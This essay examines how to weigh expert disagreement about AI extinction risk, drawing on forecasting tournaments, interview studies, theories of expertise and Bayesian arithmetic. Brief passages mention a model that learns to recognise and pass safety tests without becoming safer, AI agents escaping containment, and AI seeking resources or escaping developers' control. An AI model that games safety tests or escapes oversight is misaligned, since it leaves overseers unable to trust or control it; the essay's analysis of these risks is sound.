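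Each group would also be strongly influenced by people like themselves. The worried group would lower its estimate to 6 percent if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs, but the sceptics would not change their estimate. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters will become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think people probably respond this way because they expect their peers to change their minds only for a good reason, rather than out of tribal loyalty. Even so, the disagreement could last a long time if each side waits for its own experts to change their minds.

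### Slow change and the burden of proof

The two groups agree that AI will probably surpass humans at nearly all economically useful mental work this century, but they disagree about when it will displace humans as the main force in the world. The worried group expects this by 2045, and the sceptics expect it four centuries later. Some sceptics said that machines would also need strong physical abilities to do so, and that many less common tasks would still require people.

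Rosenberg and colleagues trace these differences to different starting points. The sceptics began by noting that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried began by noting that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them.

Both starting points have weaknesses. Most evidence about good forecasting comes from political questions with horizons of two years or less, where assuming slow change usually works. That assumption may work much less well over a period in which the sceptics themselves expect machines to overtake humans at most mental work. The example of the extinct mammals involves only one intelligent species, and many animals survived our arrival. One of the worried participants lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species went extinct once humans arose.

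The groups also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. The sceptics say that many separate things would have to go wrong for everyone to die, and they want evidence for each. The worried group replies that our survival depends on many separate things going right.

Suppose extinction requires six steps, each with a one in three chance. Its probability is then about 0.14 percent. Now suppose survival requires five safeguards to hold, each with a 95 percent chance. The probability that at least one fails is about 23 percent. I made these numbers up, but the results are close to the two groups' medians, and none of the individual chances looks absurd. A person's answer can therefore depend heavily on whether they start by listing the steps to extinction or the safeguards needed for survival.

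Both calculations treat the steps as independent, which they probably aren't. An AI that had managed the first four steps towards killing everyone would be more likely to manage the fifth, so 0.14 percent is too low. A failed safeguard may not be fatal if people notice and repair it, so 23 percent is too high. Correcting these mistakes would bring the two estimates closer together, but nobody knows by how much.

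### Laboratories and universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research. Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many said it would amplify every other danger, or that progress would outrun people's ability to understand and control it.

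Researchers disagreed about how close AI was to automating research. Those at frontier laboratories mostly saw a clear path, in which models would become very good at coding and then at research. Academics more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce the rare idea that changes a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. But one academic, a professor, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

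Interviewees in the laboratories said they had seen objections to AI fail one after another firsthand, and that their leaders encouraged discussion of runaway progress. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which people remember decades of broken promises. One said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that strong believers tend to leave universities for the laboratories, and that companies need to impress investors.

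The laboratory researchers' opinion deserves more weight than the academics' if it comes from working closer to the technology, but not if believers are simply more likely to join laboratories. The interviews cannot separate these explanations, and both are probably partly true.

The sample is also very small. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who accepted included only seven current employees of frontier laboratories and nine academics. Even in a random sample, 20 out of 25 would be compatible with a true share between about 60 and 93 percent, and this sample wasn't random. The team found some participants by searching for papers on terms such as "recursive self-improvement", and others at workshops on related subjects or through professional contacts and recommendations. People who study automated AI research are more likely to think it important. One researcher devised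 the categories, and an AI model sorted the transcripts for the main comparisons, but the team didn't measure whether a second person would have sorted them the same way.

The study is therefore useful for understanding the reasons people gave, but much less useful for estimating how common their views are. The University College London survey found no such divide between companies and universities over existential risk. The two results are compatible because few people in companies work at frontier laboratories, and because the interviewees disagreed mainly about how soon AI will improve itself.

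### How much of the disagreement is verbal?

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast and separates disagreements about definitions from those about facts, causes and morals. When people give only a p(doom), it is hard to tell which kind of disagreement separates them. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list the estimates of twelve well-known people, from 0 percent for the investor Marc Andreessen to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They warn that many of these people gave no time span and that their definitions of doom differ.

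In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance of AI causing severe harm within 1,000 years, which could mean extinction, the loss of half the population or a miserable life for the survivors. The median worried participant ended with a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. Labelling both numbers p(doom) would make the sceptic look more worried, even though the two forecasts cover different outcomes and time periods.

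People can also seem to agree when they don't. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent looks similar to Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, but Hubinger's covers only extinction within a decade, while Amodei's covers any catastrophic outcome and is usually reported without a date. If half of the catastrophes in Amodei's estimate would kill everyone, and half of those would happen within ten years, his probability of extinction within a decade would be about 2.5 to 6 percent.

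Hubinger and Yann LeCun are a better test of whether matching the definitions can remove a large disagreement.

| | Evan Hubinger | Yann LeCun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published figure | More than 10% | Less than 0.01%, or less than 1% |
| Outcome | AI kills all humans | "Doom", undefined |
| Time span | The next decade | None given |
| Chance that AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% | At most the published figure |

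Grey and Segerie list LeCun at less than 0.01 percent, while Field cites a 2023 post of his under the title "P(doom) < 1%".

Comparing LeCun's and Hubinger's probabilities for the same outcome does not narrow the gap between them. Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction in the next decade. LeCun's probability of that can't be higher than his probability of any kind of doom at any time, and is probably lower. Their estimates therefore differ by at least a factor of 10 using the figure that puts them closer, and 1,000 using the other.

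The remaining disagreement is close to the division between Field's two clusters. LeCun treats AI as a tool that engineers can correct as they go, while Hubinger says nobody yet has a plan for aligning a superintelligent AI.

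## Does building AI make someone a good judge of its risks?

Building AI makes someone a better judge of what AI systems can do now and how their training can go wrong. It helps much less in predicting how governments would respond to a dangerous system, or whether anyone would survive one. People learn to judge reliably mainly through practice with quick, clear feedback, which nobody has had for predictions about human extinction.

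### What a judge of the risk would need to know

Anyone who says that AI will probably kill everyone, or that it almost certainly won't, has to answer questions from several fields.

| Question | Who knows something relevant | Whose training doesn't help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can people build superintelligence? | AI researchers and neuroscientists; physicists, on whether a law of nature forbids it | Political scientists |
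| When? | AI engineers, chip makers, economists who study investment | Cosmologists |
| Would it pursue goals its makers did not intend? | Researchers who train models and test their behaviour; theorists of decision-making | Physicists, chip makers |
| Could people contain it? | Computer security specialists; biologists, on whether it could make a lethal disease | Cosmologists, most economists |
| How would governments and companies react? | Political scientists, historians, economists, company insiders | Physicists, most AI researchers |

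Builders also differ in what they know. Someone who makes training faster is well placed to say how soon more capable systems will arrive, but may never have tested whether a model behaves the same way when nobody seems to be checking.

A researcher can be right about most of the questions that determine extinction risk and still be very uncertain about the risk itself. Suppose a machine-learning researcher gives superintelligence an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, a 30 percent chance of having dangerous goals if it arrives, and a 50 percent chance of escaping its developers' control if it has such goals. If all three estimates are exactly right, the chance of an escape is 12 percent. Whether everyone then dies depends on whether governments and companies stop the system. If they have a 10 percent chance of failing, the risk of extinction is about 1 percent, and if they have a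 90 percent chance, it is about 11 percent. She could spend her whole career building AI without learning which figure is closer to the truth.

### Doing the work and speaking the language

In *Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is enough knowledge to contribute to a science. Interactional expertise is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the scientists and analyse what they do. An American Scientist review of the pair's later book described interactional expertise as being able to "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk".

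The idea came partly from a dispute about AI. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, recall that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought computers could not be intelligent because they have no bodies. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman almost totally disabled from birth who nevertheless spoke fluently. Collins concluded that a person who lives among people who talk about a practice can come to understand it as well as a practitioner does for the purpose of making technical judgements. He and Evans call the strongest version of the claim a bold conjecture that may be wrong. They tested it on blind people, who have spent their lives hearing others talk about what they see, expecting to find where it failed, and were surprised when they did not.

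Collins is an example. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and he learned to argue about their work although he couldn't do it. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors 4 kilometres long. Collins said that Barish did not yet know enough about noise to build them with confidence. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype was already precise enough and that the rest was engineering. LIGO detected its first gravitational wave in 2015, after a major upgrade, so Barish was right that the large machines could work. Collins knew enough to argue seriously with him and had borrowed his case from a disaffected LIGO scientist, but neither his fluency nor an insider's support made him right.

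People who build AI have contributory expertise in AI, but many have little expertise of either kind in how a very capable system might go wrong. A researcher can be excellent at computer vision and reject the argument for AI risk without being able to state it. Most of the people Field surveyed had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it.

Hawking's case is nearly the reverse. His answers on Reddit show that he understood the argument about goals and could defend it against a good objection. But he showed little sign of knowing how researchers train AI systems. In his last book, he inferred from faster computers that machines would overtake us, a mistake most AI researchers could have corrected.

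Full-time students of AI risk can usually discuss machine learning fluently, and some work in it. They also have their own speciality, but critics doubt that it amounts to real knowledge. Collins and Evans face the same difficulty with astrologers, who have a skill that takes years to learn but whom nobody should consult about radiation. They admit that they have no general rule for deciding which fields count. The best they can suggest is to ask whether a person's knowledge is continuous with that of the scientists at the centre of the subject. They think sheep farmers in Cumbria, who disagreed with government scientists about radioactive fallout, pass this test because their knowledge concerned how the sheep on those hills live.

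Much of the study of AI risk also passes this test. A researcher who trains a model, gives it a reason to deceive people and measures how often it does so is doing machine learning. Purely verbal arguments about what a superintelligence would want are harder to classify. They may be correct, but years spent refining them don't give someone the kind of authority that years of experiments do.

Collins and Evans suspect that interactional expertise also fades unless the person keeps talking to people who do the work, though they say the idea needs testing. If they are right, people who study AI risk independently have a growing problem, because frontier laboratories now publish less of their research.

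Collins and Evans also found that people just outside a specialism tend to become certain before the specialists. Outsiders learn about a scientific dispute from colleagues and journals, which leave out most of the complications. This is a reason to be wary of very confident outsiders, whether alarmed or relaxed, but it is only a tendency. Marc Andreessen, an investor who sees no risk at all, fits the pattern, but Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks doom almost certain, is a computer scientist.

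### Who is trespassing?

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and then announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested this and found no benefit, he accused them of fraud and careless work. Ballantyne (2019) uses Pauling in *Epistemic Trespassing* as an example of people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not.

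Ballantyne's analysis applies to the people who build AI as well as to Hawking and Pauling. He defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. He calls questions that need evidence or skills from several fields hybridized. His example is what caused the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which geologists, climatologists, oceanographers and palaeontologists all study.

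Whether AI will cause human extinction is a question that spans several fields, so nearly everyone who answers it with confidence goes beyond their expertise at some point. Yann LeCun is one of the world's leading experts on neural networks, but his claim that the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as a social species is about biology. Evan Hubinger knows a great deal about aligning AI systems, but his estimate of the risk of extinction also depends on what governments do.

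Ballantyne considers three excuses for trespassing. Trespassers might know that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence already settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. He thinks people are seldom entitled to any of them. Some sceptics effectively use the first when they treat research on AI risk as a pseudoscience. They could be right about parts of it, but they would need to know the research fairly well to tell. Nobody in this debate can use the second, because conclusive evidence would probably have ended the argument.

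Physicists are most likely to say that their skills carry over, and sometimes they are right. In an experiment that Ballantyne describes, boys in Cincinnati shot at an underwater target with a BB gun. Light bends at the surface, so the target was not where it seemed to be. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, boys who had learned how refraction works needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who had not. Knowing a principle helps in a new situation that the same principle governs. Hawking could therefore reasonably discuss the physical limits on computing, but he had less basis for discussing the motives of machines, which no principle of cosmology covers. Ballantyne adds that even when skills carry over, the trespasser still lacks the other field's evidence.

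Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that relevant skills excuse trespassing on other fields more often than philosophers have allowed, but only if the trespassers also know when and to whom they should defer. Hawking did fairly well by this standard. He wrote his first article on AI with Stuart Russell and took the point about survival and resources from Steve Omohundro, another AI researcher. But Russell and Omohundro were already worried about AI. When experts disagree, an outsider has to choose which of them to defer to, and he defers very little if he chooses only those who share his fears.

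Ballantyne recommends that trespassers either learn the other field or become less confident. He doesn't object to them investigating questions in that field, which is all Hawking and his co-authors asked people to do in 2014. Experts can also avoid trespassing by making a conditional claim. A machine-learning researcher could say that a certain kind of system would probably escape control if governments fail to act, and leave others to judge whether governments will act.

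Becoming less confident in an estimate of the risk can make someone more worried or less, depending on the estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 90 percent and realises that she has been making judgments about political science, which is outside her expertise, should probably lower her estimate. Someone who puts it at one in a million should probably raise his, because that figure requires him to be extremely sure that he hasn't missed anything.

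### When can we trust an expert's intuition?

Many estimates of extinction risk come from intuition more than calculation. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had spent their careers on opposite sides of a debate about intuition, tried to settle when it deserves trust. Klein admired the snap judgements of firefighters, while Kahneman was known for showing how often intuition fails. They were surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

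They concluded that skilled intuition requires a regular environment, in which reliable signs point to what will happen, and the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A nurse on a ward for newborns can sense that a baby has a serious infection before the blood test shows it, because there are early signs and she has seen many sick babies. A stock trader has no such signs to learn, because any public sign that a share was about to rise would already have raised its price. Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that good judgement develops only under particular conditions.

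Builders of AI have excellent conditions for developing good judgment about part of their work. They change how a model learns, run it, and see within hours or weeks whether it improved. With enough practice, an engineer may well have a good sense of which methods will work. Rodney Brooks's sense of how long it takes to get a robot out of the laboratory probably comes from the same kind of practice.

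But Kahneman and Klein found that professionals are usually skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others, a pattern the two call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts and much worse at spotting fraud. Professionals often can't tell where their skill ends, because an unfounded intuition feels the same as a sound one. Success at short-range tasks can also make them overconfident about long-range ones, where feedback is slow and easy to explain away. An engineer who has correctly predicted the results of a hundred training runs may feel just as sure of their predictions about the next thirty years.

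Sometimes feedback makes judgement worse. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease. Feedback could mislead AI developers in a similar but milder way. If they keep training a model until it passes their safety tests, it may have become safer, or it may only have learned to recognise a test. The developers would see the same passing results in both cases, and grow more confident with each one.

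Hawking had long practice in physics, but none of it gave him feedback about AI. People who study AI risk get some from experiments on existing models. When they discuss superintelligence, though, most of their feedback comes from colleagues, who can find flaws in an argument but can't show that its conclusion is true. Kahneman and Klein warn that people feel most confident when their information fits together, even if there is little of it and much of it is repetitive. A group that reads the same essays about AI risk for ten years could easily become surer without learning anything new, and so could a group that keeps mocking the idea with the same jokes.

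None of these people has had feedback on whether they were right to predict or dismiss extinction, because it has not happened. Smaller failures, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, give builders evidence about containment, and those who examined the logs presumably learned more than anyone who read about the escape in a newspaper. But the agents were not trying to kill anyone, and they were much less capable than a superintelligence would be.

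Builders also disagree too much for their intuitions about the risk to be generally reliable. Chess masters usually recognise a strong move when they see it. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, notes that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about the timing and dangers of AI. Hinton and LeCun have had about as much practice at building neural networks as anyone alive, yet they disagree so much about where the technology leads that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

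Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, though, and an explicit argument does not need to rest on trained intuition. Anyone can check Omohundro's reasoning about resources for flaws. Kahneman and Klein's findings are therefore a strong reason to doubt a numerical estimate that a researcher writes down after a few seconds' thought, but a much weaker reason to doubt an argument that others can inspect.

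### How well have experts predicted?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experienced, highly educated experts for long-range forecasts of political and economic events. After 15 years, he found that the experts did no better than untrained people who read newspapers, according to Kahneman and Klein. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasting is impossible because large events depend on too many accidents. As an example, they ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female.

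This conclusion goes further than Tetlock's evidence. If experts can't forecast better than newspaper readers, they have no special advantage, but a better method might still work. The study is most relevant to predicting how governments and companies would react to dangerous AI. Political scientists are the natural people to ask about governments, but Tetlock's results suggest that even they would not know what governments will do decades from now.

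For AI itself, the most quoted evidence against experts was a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reported in *How We're Predicting AI* that experts predict when human-level AI will arrive no better than non-experts, and Brooks relied on this finding. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to an error in constructing and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. AI Impacts notes in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that Armstrong and Sotala's public data do not divide people into experts and non-experts.

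The correction removes the evidence that builders are no better than others at predicting when AI will arrive, but it doesn't show that they are better. Many experts must still have been wrong, since Armstrong and Sotala also found that their predictions contradicted one another. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts guesses that such forecasts are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative, which seems about right.

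Two predictions from AI Impacts' 2016 survey can now be checked. Researchers gave even odds that AI would write good high-school essays by about 2026, and that robots would fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022. ChatGPT was writing passable essays in late 2022, several years early, but no robot could fold laundry that well by then. Two examples aren't enough to judge the whole survey, but they fit what Brooks says about robots, and they show that the same researchers can underestimate progress in software while overestimating it in robots that handle cloth.

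The best test so far is a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The 38 questions resolved so far, out of 172, cover AI, nuclear and biological weapons, and climate technology. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to four AI advances that later happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
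| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single surprise would not discredit the superforecasters, because an event with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 tries. Four surprises in the same direction look more like a shared mistake. But progress in language models was behind all four, so they should not be counted as separate failures.

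The domain experts had no such advantage on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, but the experts did so by more. In both fields the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The AI experts may have understood AI better, or specialists may just tend to expect more progress in whatever they study.

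Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, which suit such rules. The no-change rule would also predict each year that humanity will survive, and it would be right every year until humanity went extinct. A good record of predicting calm is therefore weak evidence that AI is safe.

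The institute also compared forecasters' short-range accuracy with their estimates of the long-range risks, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An earlier result had shown that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction from AI. That result is now somewhat less reassuring, because predicting what others will say is a different skill from predicting events.

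The accuracy check has limits too. Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and all were to be resolved within about three years. More results will come in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. The experts gave this a 9 percent chance, and the superforecasters gave it 1 percent.

Forecasters who fear AI can predict its progress well over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the end of 2024. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that machines able to do all human work would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Their median forecast for the best 2025 score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent.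 They were also close on several other tests, though they underestimated AI's progress in hacking competitions.

They were worse at predicting AI's effects on the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological and similar weapons to "high", and it did. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. Any estimate of extinction risk depends on effects like these as well as on test scores. People who expected AI to match all human work by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so one year of results did not favour either view.

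### Two experts who were wrong

Ernest Rutherford, whose mistake Dafoe and Russell recalled in their reply to Etzioni, had discovered the atomic nucleus. He also had good reasons for dismissing atomic energy when he spoke to a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. Physicists were then splitting atoms by firing charged particles at them, but nuclei repel such particles, so nearly all missed and the process used far more energy than it released.

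Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in The Times the next day in London, and it annoyed him. The year before, a physicist in Rutherford's laboratory had discovered the neutron, which has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. While out walking, Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, the four could release eight, and so on. After 80 doublings, each of which might take a tiny fraction of a second, there would be more than 10^24 neutrons, roughly one for every atom in half a kilogram of uranium.

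Szilard did not know of any element that would do this. His claim was conditional, as Ballantyne recommends for trespassers. He patented the idea in 1934, tried the wrong elements and had nearly given up when chemists in Berlin found at the end of 1938 that uranium splits. The first self-sustaining chain reaction followed in Chicago in December 1942.

Rutherford was right about the method he knew, but his knowledge of how atoms behaved in his experiments didn't justify ruling out methods nobody had tried. An AI researcher who says that machines will never match people, because today's methods can't get there, could be making the same mistake.

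But the story can't show that experts who dismiss a technology are usually wrong. When two chemists announced in 1989 that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, most physicists soon dismissed the claim, and they were right. To learn how often such dismissals are wrong, someone would have to collect all of them before knowing how they turned out. Szilard was also a physicist himself, so this isn't a case of an outsider defeating the experts. And the story is about whether a technology was possible. A person can be right that a technology is coming and still be wrong about how much harm it will do.

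Experts can be just as wrong when they raise the alarm. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines in that decade, in Bangladesh and Ethiopia for example, killed far fewer people than he predicted. The world's population has since more than doubled, and a smaller share of people go hungry. Ehrlich could not claim that his warning had prevented the predicted deaths, because he had said it was too late for any emergency programme to work.

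Ehrlich was an expert on populations, but mostly those of butterflies. How many people a country can feed also depends on farming and economics. Plant breeders had already developed wheat that yielded far more grain, and farmers in India and Pakistan were sowing it when the book came out. Studying butterflies had given him no practice at predicting how people would respond to a food shortage, such as by breeding better crops.

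Rutherford and Ehrlich both assumed that people would have to keep using roughly the methods they already had. New methods proved Rutherford's reassurance and Ehrlich's alarm wrong. The same assumption can make someone too calm about AI, if they think no new design will overcome the weaknesses of language models, or too frightened, if they think nobody will find a way to control the systems that succeed them. Hubinger's statement that researchers have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is good evidence about 2026, but weaker evidence about what they will have when somebody is ready to build one, especially since nobody knows when that will be.

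## How should a non-expert weigh what the experts say?

Expert opinion should change a non-expert's estimate of the risk, but usually by much less than a long list of famous names suggests. Ten warnings are ten times as much evidence as one only if the speakers formed their views independently. A warning is no evidence of danger if the speaker would have given it however small the danger was. Averaging the experts' probabilities doesn't settle what the estimate should be either, because three reasonable kinds of average can give very different results.

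The political commentator Richard Hanania wrote in 2026 that people can generally trust a consensus of experts, but that AI researchers don't have one. In the survey of December 2024, a quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 percent or more. Hanania asked what a non-expert is "supposed to do with these numbers."

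### Five kinds of evidence about experts

The philosopher Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice can't judge the subject directly and has no time to become an expert. Goldman suggests looking at the two experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and at what other experts think.

Goldman thinks that much of an expert's argument usually consists of steps only specialists can check. The argument for AI risk is unusually open to outsiders, because anyone can consider whether almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A non-expert can also reject bad arguments on both sides, such as Oren Etzioni's inference that a distant danger is no danger, or Hawking's that faster computers will be more intelligent. But outsiders can't easily judge how strongly real systems will seek resources or whether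 engineers can prevent it, and these are the points experts disagree about.

A novice who can't follow the details of a debate can still notice whether the experts answer each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show good coaching. This matters for AI risk because someone who has argued about it for twenty years will have a reply ready for any objection a computer-vision researcher raises after brief thought. Neither side won in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, where both had time to prepare.

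Other experts' opinions help only if those experts are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion, even if he is usually right. The same can be true of less slavish followers. Suppose a second expert agrees with the first 80 percent of the time when he is right, and also 80 percent of the time when he is wrong. Her agreement then adds nothing, because it doesn't help us tell whether he is right. It would add something if she had gathered her own evidence, or had checked his reasoning and might have rejected it.

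Counting AI researchers on each side can't show how large the risk is. Many people who fear AI learned the argument from the same few books, and many sceptics learned from the same teachers that AI always disappoints. An outsider can't tell how many of them checked what they learned and how many only repeated it. Goldman thinks numbers may be a good guide when nearly all experts agree, but seldom when they are divided, because a smaller group can be more reliable and more independent. Creationists, for example, would not become credible by outnumbering evolutionary biologists.

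Credentials summarize what other experts think of someone's training. They are a reason to listen to Geoffrey Hinton before the musician Grimes, who also signed the 2023 statement, but they don't help anyone choose between Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award, and there is no credential for predicting human extinction.

Experts' interests give a non-expert some guidance. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies did. The University College London survey found no such gap over existential risk between researchers at companies and universities, but comparing the two groups can't reveal a bias they share, and both may gain if AI seems powerful. Both sides in this dispute also have something at stake, so interests seldom show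 which side to believe.

Goldman thinks track records may be a non-expert's best evidence about which experts to trust. Few people today can check a prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject. This test works for predictions about AI's test scores, but not for extinction, since nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction. Short-range track records don't settle the question either, because forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-range risk.

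### How much is a warning worth?

The value of a warning depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is serious than if it isn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 5 percent chance the danger is serious, and then a speaker warns her about it. She believes there was a 60 percent chance the speaker would warn her if the danger were serious and a 20 percent chance if it were not, so the likelihood ratio is 3.

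Imagine 1,000 possible worlds that look the same to her. The danger is serious in 50 of them, and the speaker warns in 30 of those. It isn't serious in the other 950, and the speaker warns in 190 of those. Since he has warned, she is in one of those 220 worlds, and the danger is serious in 30 of them, or about 14 percent. The warning nearly triples her estimate from 5 percent, but she should still think the danger probably isn't serious.

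The calculation is quicker with odds. A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19, and a warning with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 19. A second warning triples the odds again if the two speakers' errors are independent. Now suppose that everyone who doesn't warn says there is nothing to worry about. A speaker would then have a 40 percent chance of reassuring her if the danger were serious and an 80 percent chance if it were not, so a reassurance halves the odds.

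| What the reader hears | Her odds are multiplied by | Chance that the danger is serious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One warning | 3 | 14% |
| Ten independent warnings | 59,049 | 99.97% |
| Ten warnings that rest on evidence worth two | 9 | 32% |
| Ten warnings from people who would warn in either case | 1 | 5% |
| One reassurance | 1/2 | 2.6% |
| Ten independent reassurances | 1/1,024 | 0.005% |
| Ten reassurances that rest on evidence worth two | 1/4 | 1.3% |
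| Ten reassurances from people who would reassure in either case | 1 | 5% |

Ten people saying the same thing can therefore justify near certainty, a moderate change of mind or no change at all. Real warnings about AI are not all independent, since many of the same people signed in 2023 and 2026, but they don't all come from one source either. They therefore justify something between no change and near certainty, though nobody has measured how much.

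A predictable speaker can provide strong evidence by saying something unexpected. Suppose a campaigner would warn with a probability of 99 percent if the danger were serious and 90 percent if it were not. His warnings are very weak evidence of serious danger. But if he announced that he had been wrong and the danger was small, a reader's odds that the danger is serious should fall by a factor of 10, which would lower a probability of 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. Similarly, a warning from an executive who had every reason to reassure people would be strong evidence of danger.

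The reader also needs to know who else was asked. Suppose she asks ten independent experts, and four warn her while six reassure her. The answers nearly cancel out, so her estimate rises only from 5 to about 6 percent. If she instead read a newspaper that accurately quoted only the four warnings, and she assumed no other experts had been asked, her estimate would rise to 81 percent. If the newspaper accurately quoted only the six reassurances and she made the same assumption, her estimate would fall to 0.08 percent.

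The 20 percent is the weakest part of the example, because nobody knows how often experts would warn about a technology like AI if it were harmless. Someone who thinks experts raise false alarms easily might use 50 percent instead, and one warning would raise their estimate from 5 percent to only about 6 percent. So two people can hear the same warning, reason correctly and still disagree about how much it should worry them.

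### Which average?

A non-expert may want to average the probabilities that experts give, and there are several ways to do it. Suppose five experts put the risk at 0.1, 1, 10, 25 and 90 percent. The median is the middle answer, and the arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. To find the geometric mean of odds, one converts each probability to odds (10 percent becomes 1 to 9, or 0.11), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

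| Method | Result | Result if the lowest estimate were one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Arithmetic mean | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.4% | 2.0% |

The median is the best choice for describing typical opinion, and a few wild or insincere answers can't move it far. But it doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from the middle, so it would still be 10 percent if the two most worried experts both said 99 percent.

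The arithmetic mean is the right estimate of the risk if one of the five experts has the correct probability and there is no way to tell which, because each expert then has a one in five chance of being right. The mean is 25.2 percent, and 18 of those points come from the expert who said 90 percent. Anyone who thinks this expert has much less than a one in five chance of being right should give that answer less weight.

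The geometric mean of odds makes sense if the experts all saw much the same evidence and each misjudged the odds by some random factor, too high as often as too low. It is sensitive to small probabilities, so the result changes a lot depending on whether the least worried expert says one in a thousand or one in a million, and a tiny number written down carelessly can distort it. An answer of exactly zero, such as Marc Andreessen's, makes the result zero whatever everyone else says.

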